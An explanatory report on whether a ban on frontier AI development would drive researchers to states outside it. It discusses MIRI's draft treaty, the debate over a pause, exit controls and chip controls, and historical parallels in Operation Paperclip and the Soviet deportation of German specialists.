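# Would an AI development ban drive researchers to states outside it?

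## What an AI development ban would restrict and whom it would affect

An AI development ban is a law or international agreement that forbids training AI systems beyond a set limit and doing research that would improve such systems. No country has one. Supporters mostly fear that companies will build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. A ban could leave existing AI services running, but it would end the usual work of the several thousand people who build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A government that had not accepted the ban could try to hire them. Any resulting loss of skilled people to other countries, which economists call brain drain, would depend partly on what the ban forbids and whom it covers.

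The most detailed published proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, California, that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The paper sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, though Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign it yet. The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would prohibit runs of a size that companies have already completed.

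A limit on training computation would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs a hundred times the permitted amount today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of such progress. The draft therefore also restricts research, so it would apply to people as well as data centres.

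### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII of the draft defines Restricted Research as work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient ones. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

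A technical body under American and Chinese oversight would sort Restricted Research into two classes. Controlled Research may continue, but governments must monitor it and open it to review. Banned Research must stop, and each government must prevent anyone in its territory from doing it. Governments must also not "assist, encourage, or share" Banned Research, which under the draft means they must not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply controlled tools or chips. Scher and colleagues made the list this long to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third. Each of the three governments would be in breach if it let its part go ahead.

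If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body may also change the limits of Restricted Research immediately. The change lasts thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. A researcher's lawful work could therefore become banned within a month.

A draft treaty similar to MIRI's November 2025 proposal accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article VIII of the treaty is broader than MIRI's proposal, since it restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It would automatically cover a scientist working on brain-inspired AI, whereas MIRI's proposal would cover her only if her work seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

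### How governments would watch them

Under Article IX, each government sets up an enforcement agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them where the boundaries lie and punishes those who cross them. Because the parties would not trust one another to do this honestly, the draft adds outside checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do Restricted Research, while the researcher's own government observes to prevent misconduct. They could also monitor where such people work and place permanent auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI companies.

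Article IX sets no scale of punishment, only a standard that penalties be proportionate and strong enough to deter. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that penalties "may need to be severe", and they point to the fines and imprisonment in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also raise the possibility of treating deliberately pursuing superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They expect the agreement may put technical experts out of work, and they suggest incentives alongside the penalties.

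The two drafts differ on whether to monitor where researchers are, which matters a good deal for brain drain. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX* provides for monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The November draft keeps employment status but drops whereabouts. An agency working under the November draft would learn that a researcher had quit her job, but not necessarily whether she had moved abroad. Neither version of Article IX contains an exit control, a rule that forbids people to leave a country or requires them to get permission first.

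A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), gives a better idea of what daily life under such a regime might be like. It lists 28 ways to check compliance, including monitoring software on work computers, secured offices where staff may not bring their own devices, lie detectors, and sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. Scher presents these as candidates and warns that some may prove undesirable. He considers prison sentences plausible and guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative and that is not based on data. If effort tracked the number of people, 50 to 500 of every 5,000 researchers would remain active, and a few hundred may be enough for a serious project.

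### How many people matter

Call anyone whose knowledge would help build the forbidden systems, and whose work, employment or travel the state therefore controls, a restricted expert. Nobody has a register of them. Scher and colleagues estimated their number from the credits that AI companies publish with their models:

| Model | Company | Named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
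| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 168 |
| Total | | 2,708 |

Anthropic and xAI publish no comparable lists, and other companies may also have able staff, so Scher and colleagues rounded the total up to about 5,000 researchers at top AI companies. The method is rough because each company decides whom to credit, and a list for one model misses people who worked on others.

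Far fewer people could lead such a project. Scher and colleagues put this critical group in the hundreds. Their main evidence is an interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, gave "sub-150" as the number of people he would trust to build a frontier model with a very large computing budget. This is one executive's opinion, and his test is strict, since a person can be useful to a foreign programme without being fit to run it. Broader definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and perhaps a million work for the main chip companies. Scher and colleagues settle on tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure for researchers relevant to the frontier. The choice of number matters for policy because a government can get to know 150 people individually and make each of them an offer, but could hardly do so for 70,000.

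These counts date from 2025 and are probably low by now. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That total includes non-research staff such as salespeople and lawyers, but it is about as large as Scher and colleagues' estimate of the research staff of the whole top tier.

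OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results. If that division of labour holds, a foreign programme with access to such a system would need fewer junior researchers and would depend more on the few people with good judgement.

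### Which states, and by which routes

A state can be outside the ban by never joining, or by joining and secretly breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues treat both as threats to their agreement. A non-party state could advertise posts, publish salaries and let its recruits put their names on papers. But it would have trouble equipping them, because parties would by default refuse to sell it AI chips. A party that cheats may have plenty of chips on its territory, under inspection, but it has to hide the project and everyone in it. A party can also become a non-party by withdrawing on twelve months' notice, as MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement explains.

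Under MIRI's plan, China is a founding member, so American researchers could continue banned work there only if China cheated, and China would then already have experts of its own. All six companies in the table are American or Chinese, so a state that stayed out of a joint US–Chinese ban would start with few people who had worked on a frontier model, and foreign experts would be very valuable to it. If the United States acted alone, China would be outside the ban, and a fifth of those named in the table (544 of 2,708) already work for its companies. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a lone American pause.

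A country can lose an expert in three ways. She can move abroad, she can work remotely from home for a foreign employer, or another state can take her through targeted recruitment or force. Remote work counts as brain drain here even though nobody crosses a border. Scher and colleagues list wartime precedents for states taking experts, including the Alsos Mission, in which Britain and the United States captured German nuclear scientists partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. Recruiting or holding a person mainly to keep her from a rival is called denial, and states inside a ban could practise it as well as states outside.

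### A simple decision rule

For an expert who has a choice, a rough rule helps to keep the arguments apart. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms for AI researchers under a ban. The expert leaves if

*pay abroad + value of continuing the work − moving costs − expected penalties > pay at home + value of permitted work*

"Value" means what the expert gets from the work besides money, such as interest, status or the sense of acting on a conviction. It can be negative. A researcher who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, for example, may need a lot of money to keep building it. Moving costs include disruption to family, having to live in a new language and no longer being able to return easily. The expected penalty is the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A push is anything that lowers the right-hand side, and a pull is anything a destination adds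 to the left-hand side.

| Policy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Ban on research | Lowers pay at home and the value of permitted work |
| Heavier punishments | Raise expected penalties |
| Interviews, auditors and monitoring | Raise expected penalties, but lower the value of permitted work |
| Retention incentives (pay, status, security or research opportunities for those who stay and comply) | Raise pay at home or the value of permitted work |
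| Redirection programmes (civilian research jobs for weapons experts) | Raise pay at home and the value of permitted work |
| Exit controls | Raise moving costs |
| Talent programmes (foreign state schemes that reward experts for coming) | Raise pay abroad and often lower moving costs |
| Refusal to sell chips to non-party states | Lowers the value of continuing the work there |

Anthropic's pay is unusually high. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reported from the company's prospectus that compensation cost averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1.3 million a year, averaged over all staff. Much of it is stock, whose value would presumably fall if a ban stopped the company from building better models.

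Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban leaves an expert with a permitted job at $400,000 a year while a foreign state offers her $1 million. She also values her old research at $200,000 a year more than the permitted kind. If she sees a 10 percent chance each year of a punishment she would pay $5 million to avoid, the expected penalty is $500,000 a year, and she leaves unless moving costs her more than $300,000 a year. If closer monitoring doubles the chance of punishment to 20 percent, the expected penalty rises to $1 million and she stays, even if moving is free. But if the same monitoring also makes her permitted job worth $500,000 a year less to her, the two effects cancel. Much of the disagreement about whether controls would keep researchers or drive them out is about which of these effects is larger.

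The rule needs adjusting for researchers who work remotely or emigrate, and it does not apply to experts whom a state takes by force, because they do not choose to go. A remote worker has almost no moving costs, but her own country's police can still arrest her. An emigrant faces the penalty only if the host state hands her over or she wants to come home.

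## Four views on whether researchers would leave

Writers on AI policy disagree about how many researchers a ban would drive abroad and how much that would matter. Some expect a damaging exodus. MIRI expects most researchers to obey the law and thinks governments could pay or monitor the rest. Chinese practice in 2026 implies the harsher view that the state should decide who may leave. Some arguments for regulating AI chips suggest that departures would do little harm if the destination had no chips. A government could act on several of these views at once. MIRI's plan, for example, combines pay, monitoring and a refusal to sell chips to states outside the agreement.

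### A ban drives research abroad

Nora Belrose made this argument in a September 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, when she was head of interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at the research group EleutherAI. The essay opposes a "pause", a possibly temporary government ban on developing more advanced AI.

Belrose distinguished the pause its supporters would like, a treaty binding every state that might build powerful AI, from the one governments would probably adopt. She thought such a treaty very unlikely, because each state could gain economically and militarily by refusing to sign, or by signing and carrying on in secret. So she assumed that one or more Western countries would pause while others continued. She expected this to cause a "brain drain of the least safety-conscious AI researchers" to companies based outside the pause, though some could work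 for those companies remotely from their Western homes. She also expected illegal labs inside the pausing countries to rent computing power abroad to avoid detection, and governments outside to promote their own AI research, hoping to get ahead while they had the chance.

The argument needs four premises:

- At least one state that could build advanced AI stays outside the ban.
- That state wants the researchers and can equip them.
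- Enough researchers would rather continue their old work than accept permitted work at home, despite the penalties.
- The people who go are less careful than the people who stay.

Belrose did not estimate how many researchers would leave. She conceded that parts of her account were probably wrong, but thought it fit how people and governments have behaved in the past.

Belrose also worried about how a pause would end. She assumed that AI would keep improving outside the pause, only somewhat more slowly, and that voters and companies at home would demand an end to it as foreign rivals caught up. If the government then lifted it in a hurry, companies could immediately train much larger models on chips that had improved in the meantime. Belrose thought nearly all the catastrophic risk from badly aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, came from sudden jumps of this kind. On her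 account, a brain drain would therefore do harm both by moving the work to less careful labs and by shortening the time the pause could last.

Her claim about who would go follows fairly naturally from the decision rule in the previous section. Under that rule, a researcher who fears superintelligence puts little or no value on building it, and so is less likely to accept a foreign lab's offer than a colleague who is offered the same salary but thinks the danger is imaginary.

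Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 of 5,000 researchers are unconcerned about the risks and 3,000 are worried. If 10 percent of the unconcerned and 1 percent of the worried leave, foreign labs gain 200 unconcerned researchers and 30 worried ones. The unconcerned were 40 percent of the workforce but are 87 percent of those who left. A government that looked only at the total would see a loss of less than 5 percent and might think the policy was working, but the foreign labs would have gained few people likely to object to a dangerous experiment. The departures would also select for people with less respect for rules, since anyone who joined a foreign lab in breach of the law at home was willing to break the law.

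Carelessness and ability are different traits, however, and Belrose did not claim that the most able researchers would leave. Those researchers would presumably get the best foreign offers, but their own government would also watch them most closely and have the most reason to pay them.

But she also expected a pause to damage safety research, because researchers could test their ideas only on older models and would need official approval for work that might also make AI more capable. A careful researcher who agreed with her would have an ethical reason to move to wherever the newest models were. If many did, those who left would be a more mixed group than she predicted. The selection effect is plausible, but its size depends on how much safety work a ban allows.

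David Manheim, who had written *What's in a Pause?* for the same debate, replied that Belrose was attacking a proposal that its supposed supporters did not make. He agreed with much of her case, and had himself written that nobody could yet monitor an immediate, temporary pause and that a halt by a single country would favour the least responsible developers. He wanted governments to start monitoring large-scale computing, make clear that existing laws apply to AI, and commit to building international rules, with national limits on the most dangerous models as a step towards a global moratorium. He also argued that treaties seldom backfire, even when they achieve less than intended.

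Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap does not make the later agreement any more likely. She expected governments either to end up with "a pause with an insufficiently large coalition" or to give up and have no pause. She also said she would oppose even an effective worldwide pause, because she feared the institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

Manheim and Belrose disagree mostly about the coalition, and hardly at all about researchers. Manheim gave no reason to think that researchers would stay put if only a few countries had a ban. Belrose assumed that researchers would have somewhere to go, so the prediction has little bearing on a ban that covers nearly every capable state.

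Supporters of a pause still make Manheim's point. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a later blog post, responds to the claim that they want America to stop alone. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes that the goal is not for a country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". It also quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. If "conditional" means that each party stops only if the others do, this sequence would avoid a period in which only American researchers were idle and Chinese companies could hire them. It would not deal with a third state that refused to join at the end.

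The brain-drain argument has continued beyond the 2023 debate, and people on both sides now use it. Opponents of a pause warn that it would push work underground or towards less cooperative states. Some supporters of a treaty warn that even a few relocations could disproportionately help a programme outside it, and conclude that the treaty must include as many states as possible.

### Most would comply, and governments can pay and watch the rest

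Scher and colleagues at MIRI take a more favourable view of AI researchers. They write in the notes to their draft treaty that "most researchers want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens," but cite no survey for this judgement. They suggest that a government could begin by restricting the publication and funding of dangerous research, and they expect any step that makes such work socially unacceptable to have a large effect.

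The implied reasoning is that a researcher gets more than a salary from her work, including publications, the respect of colleagues and a career she can describe to her family. If conferences reject the work, investors cannot pay for it and former colleagues consider it disgraceful, it loses much of its value even before the police arrest anyone. In the decision rule, the norm lowers the value of continuing the work at home and, to some extent, abroad.

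Some of this might happen without compulsion. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, thought Manheim was too strict in calling a unilateral halt "not credible without assurances" and pointed out that scientists have restrained themselves voluntarily before. He supported a voluntary moratorium but doubted it would be enough by itself.

The second part of MIRI's case is that the number of people is manageable. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given a few months before MIRI published the draft, Scher (2025) put the technical staff of the top AI companies at 1,000 or 2,000. The later figure of 5,000 is several times as large, so these counts are rough. Either number is tiny compared with the world's tens of millions of software engineers, and a determined government could keep track of that many people. Scher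 said his optimism holds only while humans, not AI systems, do most of the research.

MIRI proposes paying researchers whom law and custom would not restrain. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Paperclip, in which the American government used generous salaries to recruit German rocket engineers after the Second World War. They also cite the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, as a sign that incentives can complement penalties. The centre is the closer model, because MIRI's proposal would pay AI researchers to stop doing what they do best, whereas the German engineers could go on building rockets.

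MIRI would rely on informers as well as inspectors to catch people who refuse the money. Under Article X of the draft, governments would offer asylum and safe travel to people who report violations, and would protect their families. Scher and colleagues also suggest financial rewards. With these offers in place, each person a secret project hires adds to its risk of exposure. If each member had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project of ten people would have about a 10 percent chance of exposure, and a project of a hundred would have about a 63 percent chance. The 1 percent figure is invented, and the calculation probably overstates how well informers would work, since people who join an illegal project are less likely than average to report one. Informers also wouldn't help against a state outside the ban that runs its programme openly.

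MIRI expects few states to stay outside a ban. Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose economic sanctions on reluctant states. In his talk, Scher suggested treating states that persist with dangerous AI development like North Korea, including by banning visas and freezing assets. A researcher tempted by a high salary in such a state would have to consider whether she could spend the money elsewhere or visit her parents.

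The weakness of the compliance view is that it covers only most researchers. If 95 percent of 5,000 researchers complied, 250 would not. That is more than the 150 or so people whom David Luan of Amazon would have trusted to lead the development of a frontier model, although there is no reason to think they would be the same people. The view therefore depends on how a small and unusually sought-after group behaves, and a survey showing overwhelming support for obeying the law among ordinary AI researchers might not settle the question.

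Scher acknowledges that watching people would be difficult. He called verification of the research ban "a pretty tough part" of the plan and described his list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach", in which governments try everything and hope that it works. He also considers it unsettled whether the US Constitution's protection of free speech would permit a ban on sharing research. If a court struck the ban down, researchers could legally continue.

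### The state should control departure

Alexander Yen, a doctoral researcher in international relations at Oxford, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* (2026) that China is beginning to govern elite scientists and engineers as it governs other strategic assets. His evidence is a press report of travel restrictions on AI staff at private companies and a set of official rules on investment abroad that took effect on 1 July 2026. In the translation Yen quotes, the rules restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders", along with technical guidance and training abroad, where these relate to exports that China prohibits.

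Yen quotes no Chinese official explaining the rules, but their wording makes the logic fairly clear. A government gains little by banning the export of a technology if the engineers who understand it can go abroad, so the rules treat an engineer's foreign assignment as a way of exporting the technology. American law has a milder version of this idea. Under the "deemed export" rule, which Scher and colleagues cite, an organisation needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even if neither leaves the country. The rule does not restrict the foreign national's travel.

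China imposed its controls to protect an AI industry that it wants to expand, so applying its example to a ban is an inference. But the case for exit controls is in some ways stronger under a ban. Pay may not keep an expert at home. A state outside the ban may expect great wealth or military power from her work, while her own government has forbidden that work and can pay her only for something it values less, or for doing nothing. The foreign state therefore has more reason to keep raising its offer. Threats of punishment also lose most of their force once she reaches a country that will not send her back. An exit control would take effect before she left, and if only a few hundred people matter, the government would need to impose it only on them.

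The usual objection to keeping researchers in a country against their will is that unhappy people do poor research. This matters to a state racing to build better AI, but a state enforcing a ban needs only that its experts not build the forbidden systems. The policy hasn't failed if a resentful researcher stops working on AI altogether. This may be the best argument for exit controls under a ban. However, it assumes that she isn't working over the internet for a foreign employer, which border controls can't prevent.

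Supporters of a ban in open societies have not ruled out this kind of control. In his talk, Scher raised the question of whether AI researchers would lose their freedom of movement. He answered that the American government already tries hard to stop intelligence and military staff from defecting, and that it could apply the same methods to AI "if we wanted". The comparison is imperfect because intelligence officers accept restrictions when they take the job, while AI researchers at private companies, as Yen points out, are ordinarily free to leave for a better one.

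Yen opposes copying China. He argues that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia became centres of science because talented people could arrive, work and leave again, and he does not want open societies to become "gilded cages". He would rather give researchers better funding and attach conditions where the public has paid for their training or equipment. These might include a waiting period before they join certain employers, repayment of costs, or a duty to report where they work next. But he accepts that if open societies do nothing, their best researchers may leave "while rivals reserve the power to keep theirs home".

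A ban would weaken Yen's objection, because a country that has forbidden frontier research no longer needs to attract frontier researchers. But it would still want people for medical AI, robotics and other permitted work. Many of them have skills that overlap with frontier research, and they might avoid a country that could later classify them as restricted experts and stop them from leaving. Some experts might also leave before the controls began if they saw them coming. The control view therefore depends on a government being able to act quickly, identify whom to stop and keep the list short.

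### Chips decide the matter

If a state outside the ban cannot get enough advanced chips, the people it recruits may have little to work with. A government that trusted this argument could let researchers travel and spend its effort on controlling hardware. It would have to believe four things:

1. Advanced AI will continue to need large numbers of specialised chips.
2. Members of the ban control the supply of those chips.
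3. States outside cannot smuggle, rent or manufacture enough of their own.
4. The researchers who leave will not soon find ways to manage with far fewer.

Scher makes much of the case for the first two. He said chips are expensive "physical objects which are nice and monitorable", and he guessed that about three factories in the world make the main processors for AI. A government can count chips as they leave a factory, which it cannot do with ideas. Scher and colleagues add that one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and they judge that the supply chain would be hard to copy in secret. They acknowledge that China already has the beginnings of its own supply chain.

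The draft treaty would not by itself prevent a company in a non-party state from renting chips in a member state and using them over the internet. But inspectors would monitor those chips and could stop a large training run. Scher and colleagues say that members could also cut off remote access. A researcher who had moved abroad would then need chips located outside the member states, or hidden inside them.

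Controls on chips are also politically attractive because they intrude less on people's lives than interviews, auditors or exit permits. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, an essay defending pause advocacy against a critic named Leicht, predicts that if fear of AI becomes politically powerful but full agreement is out of reach, the second-best pause will probably be "compute governance via hardware enabled mechanisms". These mechanisms are chip features that let someone else check or limit how the chips are used. Such a ban might leave researchers free to publish and travel, which would give them less reason to leave but would also make the ban less protected if they did.

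Scher and colleagues think departures could do harm, because better algorithms can make up for missing chips. They worry especially about kinds of AI unlike today's, because these might need much less computing power and a few researchers could pursue them on ordinary machines.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on controlling chips alone, because the researchers who might leave include those most able to reduce the need for chips. Hardware is also getting cheaper, which adds to the threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability. Belrose noted that the computing power a fixed sum buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If both trends continued for five years, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall to about a thousandth of what it was (3⁵ is 243, and two doublings make it 972). MIRI's research restrictions would not bind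 a state outside the ban, so such a state could at least keep working on algorithms if it recruited the right people.

A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, evidently Leicht himself, goes further. He expects a pause to send motivated people looking for other routes to advanced AI, perhaps ones chosen to escape enforcers' notice, and he thinks those routes would depend less on a complex international chip supply. He says "AGI in a cave" would become more likely again (AGI is AI that matches people across all mental tasks). Nobody knows whether such a route exists, but the possibility means that chip controls are better seen as delaying advanced AI, and the length of the delay depends partly on who has left.

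### The questions on which the views turn

A rough formula shows how the four positions are related:

*gain to states outside the ban = number of experts × share who leave × share of leavers who go to such states × what each can add there*

Because the terms are multiplied, a very small value for any one of them keeps the gain small, so Belrose's argument requires every term to be large enough to matter. MIRI hopes to keep the share who leave low by making it attractive to stay, and an exit control would do the same by force. Chip controls reduce what each person can add. The formula also treats experts as interchangeable, which they are not. Ten experienced leaders who joined a competent local team might achieve far more than a hundred engineers without anyone to direct them.

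The disagreements come down to five cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind.

| Crux | A ban drives research abroad | Most comply; pay and watch the rest | Control departure | Chips decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does restriction raise departures? | Must be yes | Must be only a little | Yes, unless the state prevents it | Matters little |
| Where do leavers go? | To capable states outside the ban | Few such states should remain | To rivals that can outbid the home state | Matters only if the destination has chips |
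| What can they build there? | Enough to threaten the ban | Less if members deny chips | Enough to justify coercion | Little, for as long as chips stay scarce |
| Do incentives hold them? | Not the least careful | Must be yes, including for the top few hundred | Not reliably | Helpful but not essential |
| Do legal barriers help or backfire? | Backfire, by pushing people out or underground | Help, if proportionate and combined with pay | Must help | Barriers on chips matter more than barriers on people |

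Where researchers would go depends heavily on which states have joined the ban. If the United States acted alone, its researchers could move to companies in China that already have chips and experienced staff, and the chip argument would be much weaker. If both countries joined and complied, researchers who left would have to choose among states with far fewer chips and experienced staff. Some would probably leave AI altogether or move to another country inside the ban. They would appear in emigration statistics without helping to build a forbidden system.

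How strict a government needs to be with the researchers who stay also depends on what those who leave could build. If a handful of experts could make real progress on ordinary hardware, the government would have to retain nearly all of them, and even a very generous pay scheme would look inadequate. If they would need a large data centre, the ban could still work if some left, and the government could avoid the harshest controls, which might themselves drive researchers away.

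Pay and legal barriers are hard to judge separately because each changes the effect of the other. A researcher with a good permitted job has more to lose by breaking the law, so the same penalty deters her more. But if the government also takes away her passport, she may stop trusting its promises about the job. An exit control could prevent some departures this year while making people more eager to leave when they can.

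## German specialists recruited by the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, thousands of its weapons engineers lost their employer, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all wanted them. Scher and colleagues cite the American effort as a precedent for paying experts generously. The Soviet effort is at least as instructive, because it began with job offers and ended with soldiers taking specialists from their homes. Both efforts bear on two questions that divide the four views: whether recruited experts give a state a capability it would otherwise lack, and whether it is mainly the experts or the recruiters who cause the movement.

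Rocket engineers are the best-documented group. Before and during the war, Wernher von Braun's team at Peenemünde developed the V-2, a ballistic missile that carried a 2,000-pound warhead about 200 miles and flew too fast to intercept. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had anything comparable. The Americans then acquired most of the team's leaders, and the Soviets acquired a group of mostly less senior people.

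### Operation Paperclip

By January 1945 von Braun and his closest colleagues were preparing to move to a part of Germany that American troops would probably reach first, so that they could surrender to the Americans. One rocket engineer, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, recalled that they despised the French, were "mortally afraid of the Soviets" and doubted that Britain could afford them. They surrendered to the US Army and brought thirteen years of technical documents. American troops also took parts for about 100 missiles from the underground V-2 factory near Nordhausen, which was in the zone promised to the Soviet Union. On 20 June von Braun and about 1,000 other engineers and family members crossed into the American zone ahead of the Red Army.

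A month later, on 20 July, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set up Project Overcast to recruit German specialists for the war against Japan and for military research afterwards. Japan surrendered within weeks, leaving only the research. Recruits were offered contracts of up to a year and had to leave their families in Germany. In 1946 the project became Operation Paperclip, and that September President Harry Truman approved a larger and longer-term version, which let specialists bring their families and gave them a route to citizenship. The first recruits had accepted Overcast's terms and an army post in the Texas desert, so generous pay cannot be the main reason they went.

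Paperclip is usually said to have brought more than 1,600 scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States between 1945 and 1959. Christoph Mick's *Serving Two Dictators* says that the Western Allies together took only "a few hundred" and relied mainly on captured documents. The figures may be compatible if Mick means only the first years after the war. Only 127 of the Paperclip recruits were veterans of the V-2 programme, the group that later became famous.

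The US armed services requested specialists by skill, and a committee of military intelligence officers, the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency, checked their pasts. Truman's policy excluded anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi or had actively supported Nazi militarism. Strictly applied, it would have excluded some of the people the services most wanted. Von Braun had been an SS officer, and in 1947 American occupation officials described him as a potential security threat. The agency asked the officials to reconsider such reports, and the next report on him was milder.

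Involvement in the V-2 factory was a worse problem than party membership. Thousands of concentration camp prisoners died there from exhaustion or were killed by SS guards. Mick writes that the leading rocket specialists regularly visited the tunnels, and that Arthur Rudolph, one of von Braun's senior engineers, was among those who had asked for prisoners. Rudolph later managed the development of the Saturn V moon rocket. In 1984 he left the United States and gave up his citizenship instead of contesting a government case about the factory. The United States had wanted experts badly enough to bend its own rules to admit them. A state outside an AI ban would have less to overlook, since a recruit's only offence might be the work it was hiring her to do.

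The Allies also recruited to deny experts to one another, and in Mick's account this mattered as much to them as the knowledge itself. At Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, Britain held the leading nuclear physicists whom the Alsos Mission had captured. British planners also listed about 1,500 specialists to remove from Germany, by force if necessary, because they feared these people could help the Soviet Union build a superior bomber fleet. Only about 100 of those Britain moved in 1946 and 1947 chose to work for it. The size of such a programme reflects how much a government fears its rival and is a poor measure of how many experts wanted to leave home.

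### Soviet recruitment and the deportation of October 1946

Soviet engineers who reached Peenemünde and Nordhausen found few senior Germans there. Boris Chertok, a guidance engineer, sent agents into the American zone to win some back. They offered high pay, food rations and, most attractively, work inside Germany, which von Braun had failed to get from the Americans. Few of the Germans accepted.

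The most important exception was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight control system, who had turned down a job in the United States. According to Smithsonian magazine, historians have suggested that he held left-wing views and did not want a minor role under von Braun. Chertok thought the main reason was that Gröttrup, and even more so his wife Irmgard, wanted to stay in Germany. The Soviets paid him $1,250 a month and moved a merchant out of a large house to make room for the family. He took charge of hundreds of Germans reconstructing the V-2 at the Institute Rabe in Bleicherode, near the factory. In 1946 the Soviets placed this work under a larger organisation, the Institute Nordhausen.

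Most of the specialists who later went to the Soviet Union had joined laboratories in the Soviet zone voluntarily, but many had few alternatives. Mick writes that food was more tempting than money in the first months after the war. The physicist Heinz Barwich explained that he was 33 and unemployed, with three small children and a fourth on the way. The physicist Manfred von Ardenne later said that he had helped with the Soviet atomic bomb to create a balance of power. Mick doubts that this was his motive, because von Ardenne had earlier offered his services to the Americans, and the Red Army happened to reach Berlin first.

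Stalin's government then broke the promise that had attracted people like Gröttrup. On 13 May 1946 Stalin signed a secret decree ordering the missile work and its German staff to be moved to the Soviet Union by the end of the year. Ivan Serov, who ran the secret police in the Soviet zone, planned the transfer as a surprise so that nobody would flee. On the night of 21 October, Gröttrup and several colleagues were at a party after a technical meeting. At about four the next morning, Soviet troops began collecting specialists and their families across the zone. The troops handed out papers promising a five-year contract and helped people pack.

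Some 2,500 security officers took part in this operation, called Osoaviakhim, along with regular troops, and 92 trains carried the families east. Mick counts about 2,300 experts taken that night and about 3,000 between 1945 and 1947. The CIA's 1954 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*, gives a total of 3,500. Including relatives, the October operation may have moved 7,000 people, but only about 500 of them were rocket engineers or their families. Most of the other specialists worked on aircraft or nuclear research.

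Gröttrup dictated a letter of protest on the train. His case is hard to classify as either push or pull, because he had chosen his employer largely so that he could stay at home, and that choice put him within reach of the Soviet police. AI researchers could make a similar choice by working remotely for a state outside the ban. They would be at less risk of deportation as long as another government protected them. Those who moved would depend on the host keeping its word, and a host that had recruited them partly to keep them from its rivals would have a reason not to let them leave.

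### Work on Gorodomlya

The Soviet Union paid and housed its German specialists better than most of its own engineers. Those with doctorates earned 6,000 roubles a month, as much as Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of Soviet long-range missiles. Gröttrup earned 4,500, while Korolev's deputy, Vasily Mishin, earned 2,500. The Gröttrups had a six-room villa outside Moscow and a BMW with a driver, while many Soviet rocket engineers were waiting for a single room.

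About half of the rocket group went straight to Gorodomlya, a wooded island about 200 miles north-west of Moscow, and most of the others joined them by 1948. The guidance expert Kurt Magnus, one of the Germans there, called it a "Gulag-de-luxe". Barbed wire surrounded the settlement, and residents could leave only with a permit and a Soviet escort. The first apartments had no baths and were infested with bedbugs. The Germans planted gardens, built a tennis court and sent their children to a school on the island.

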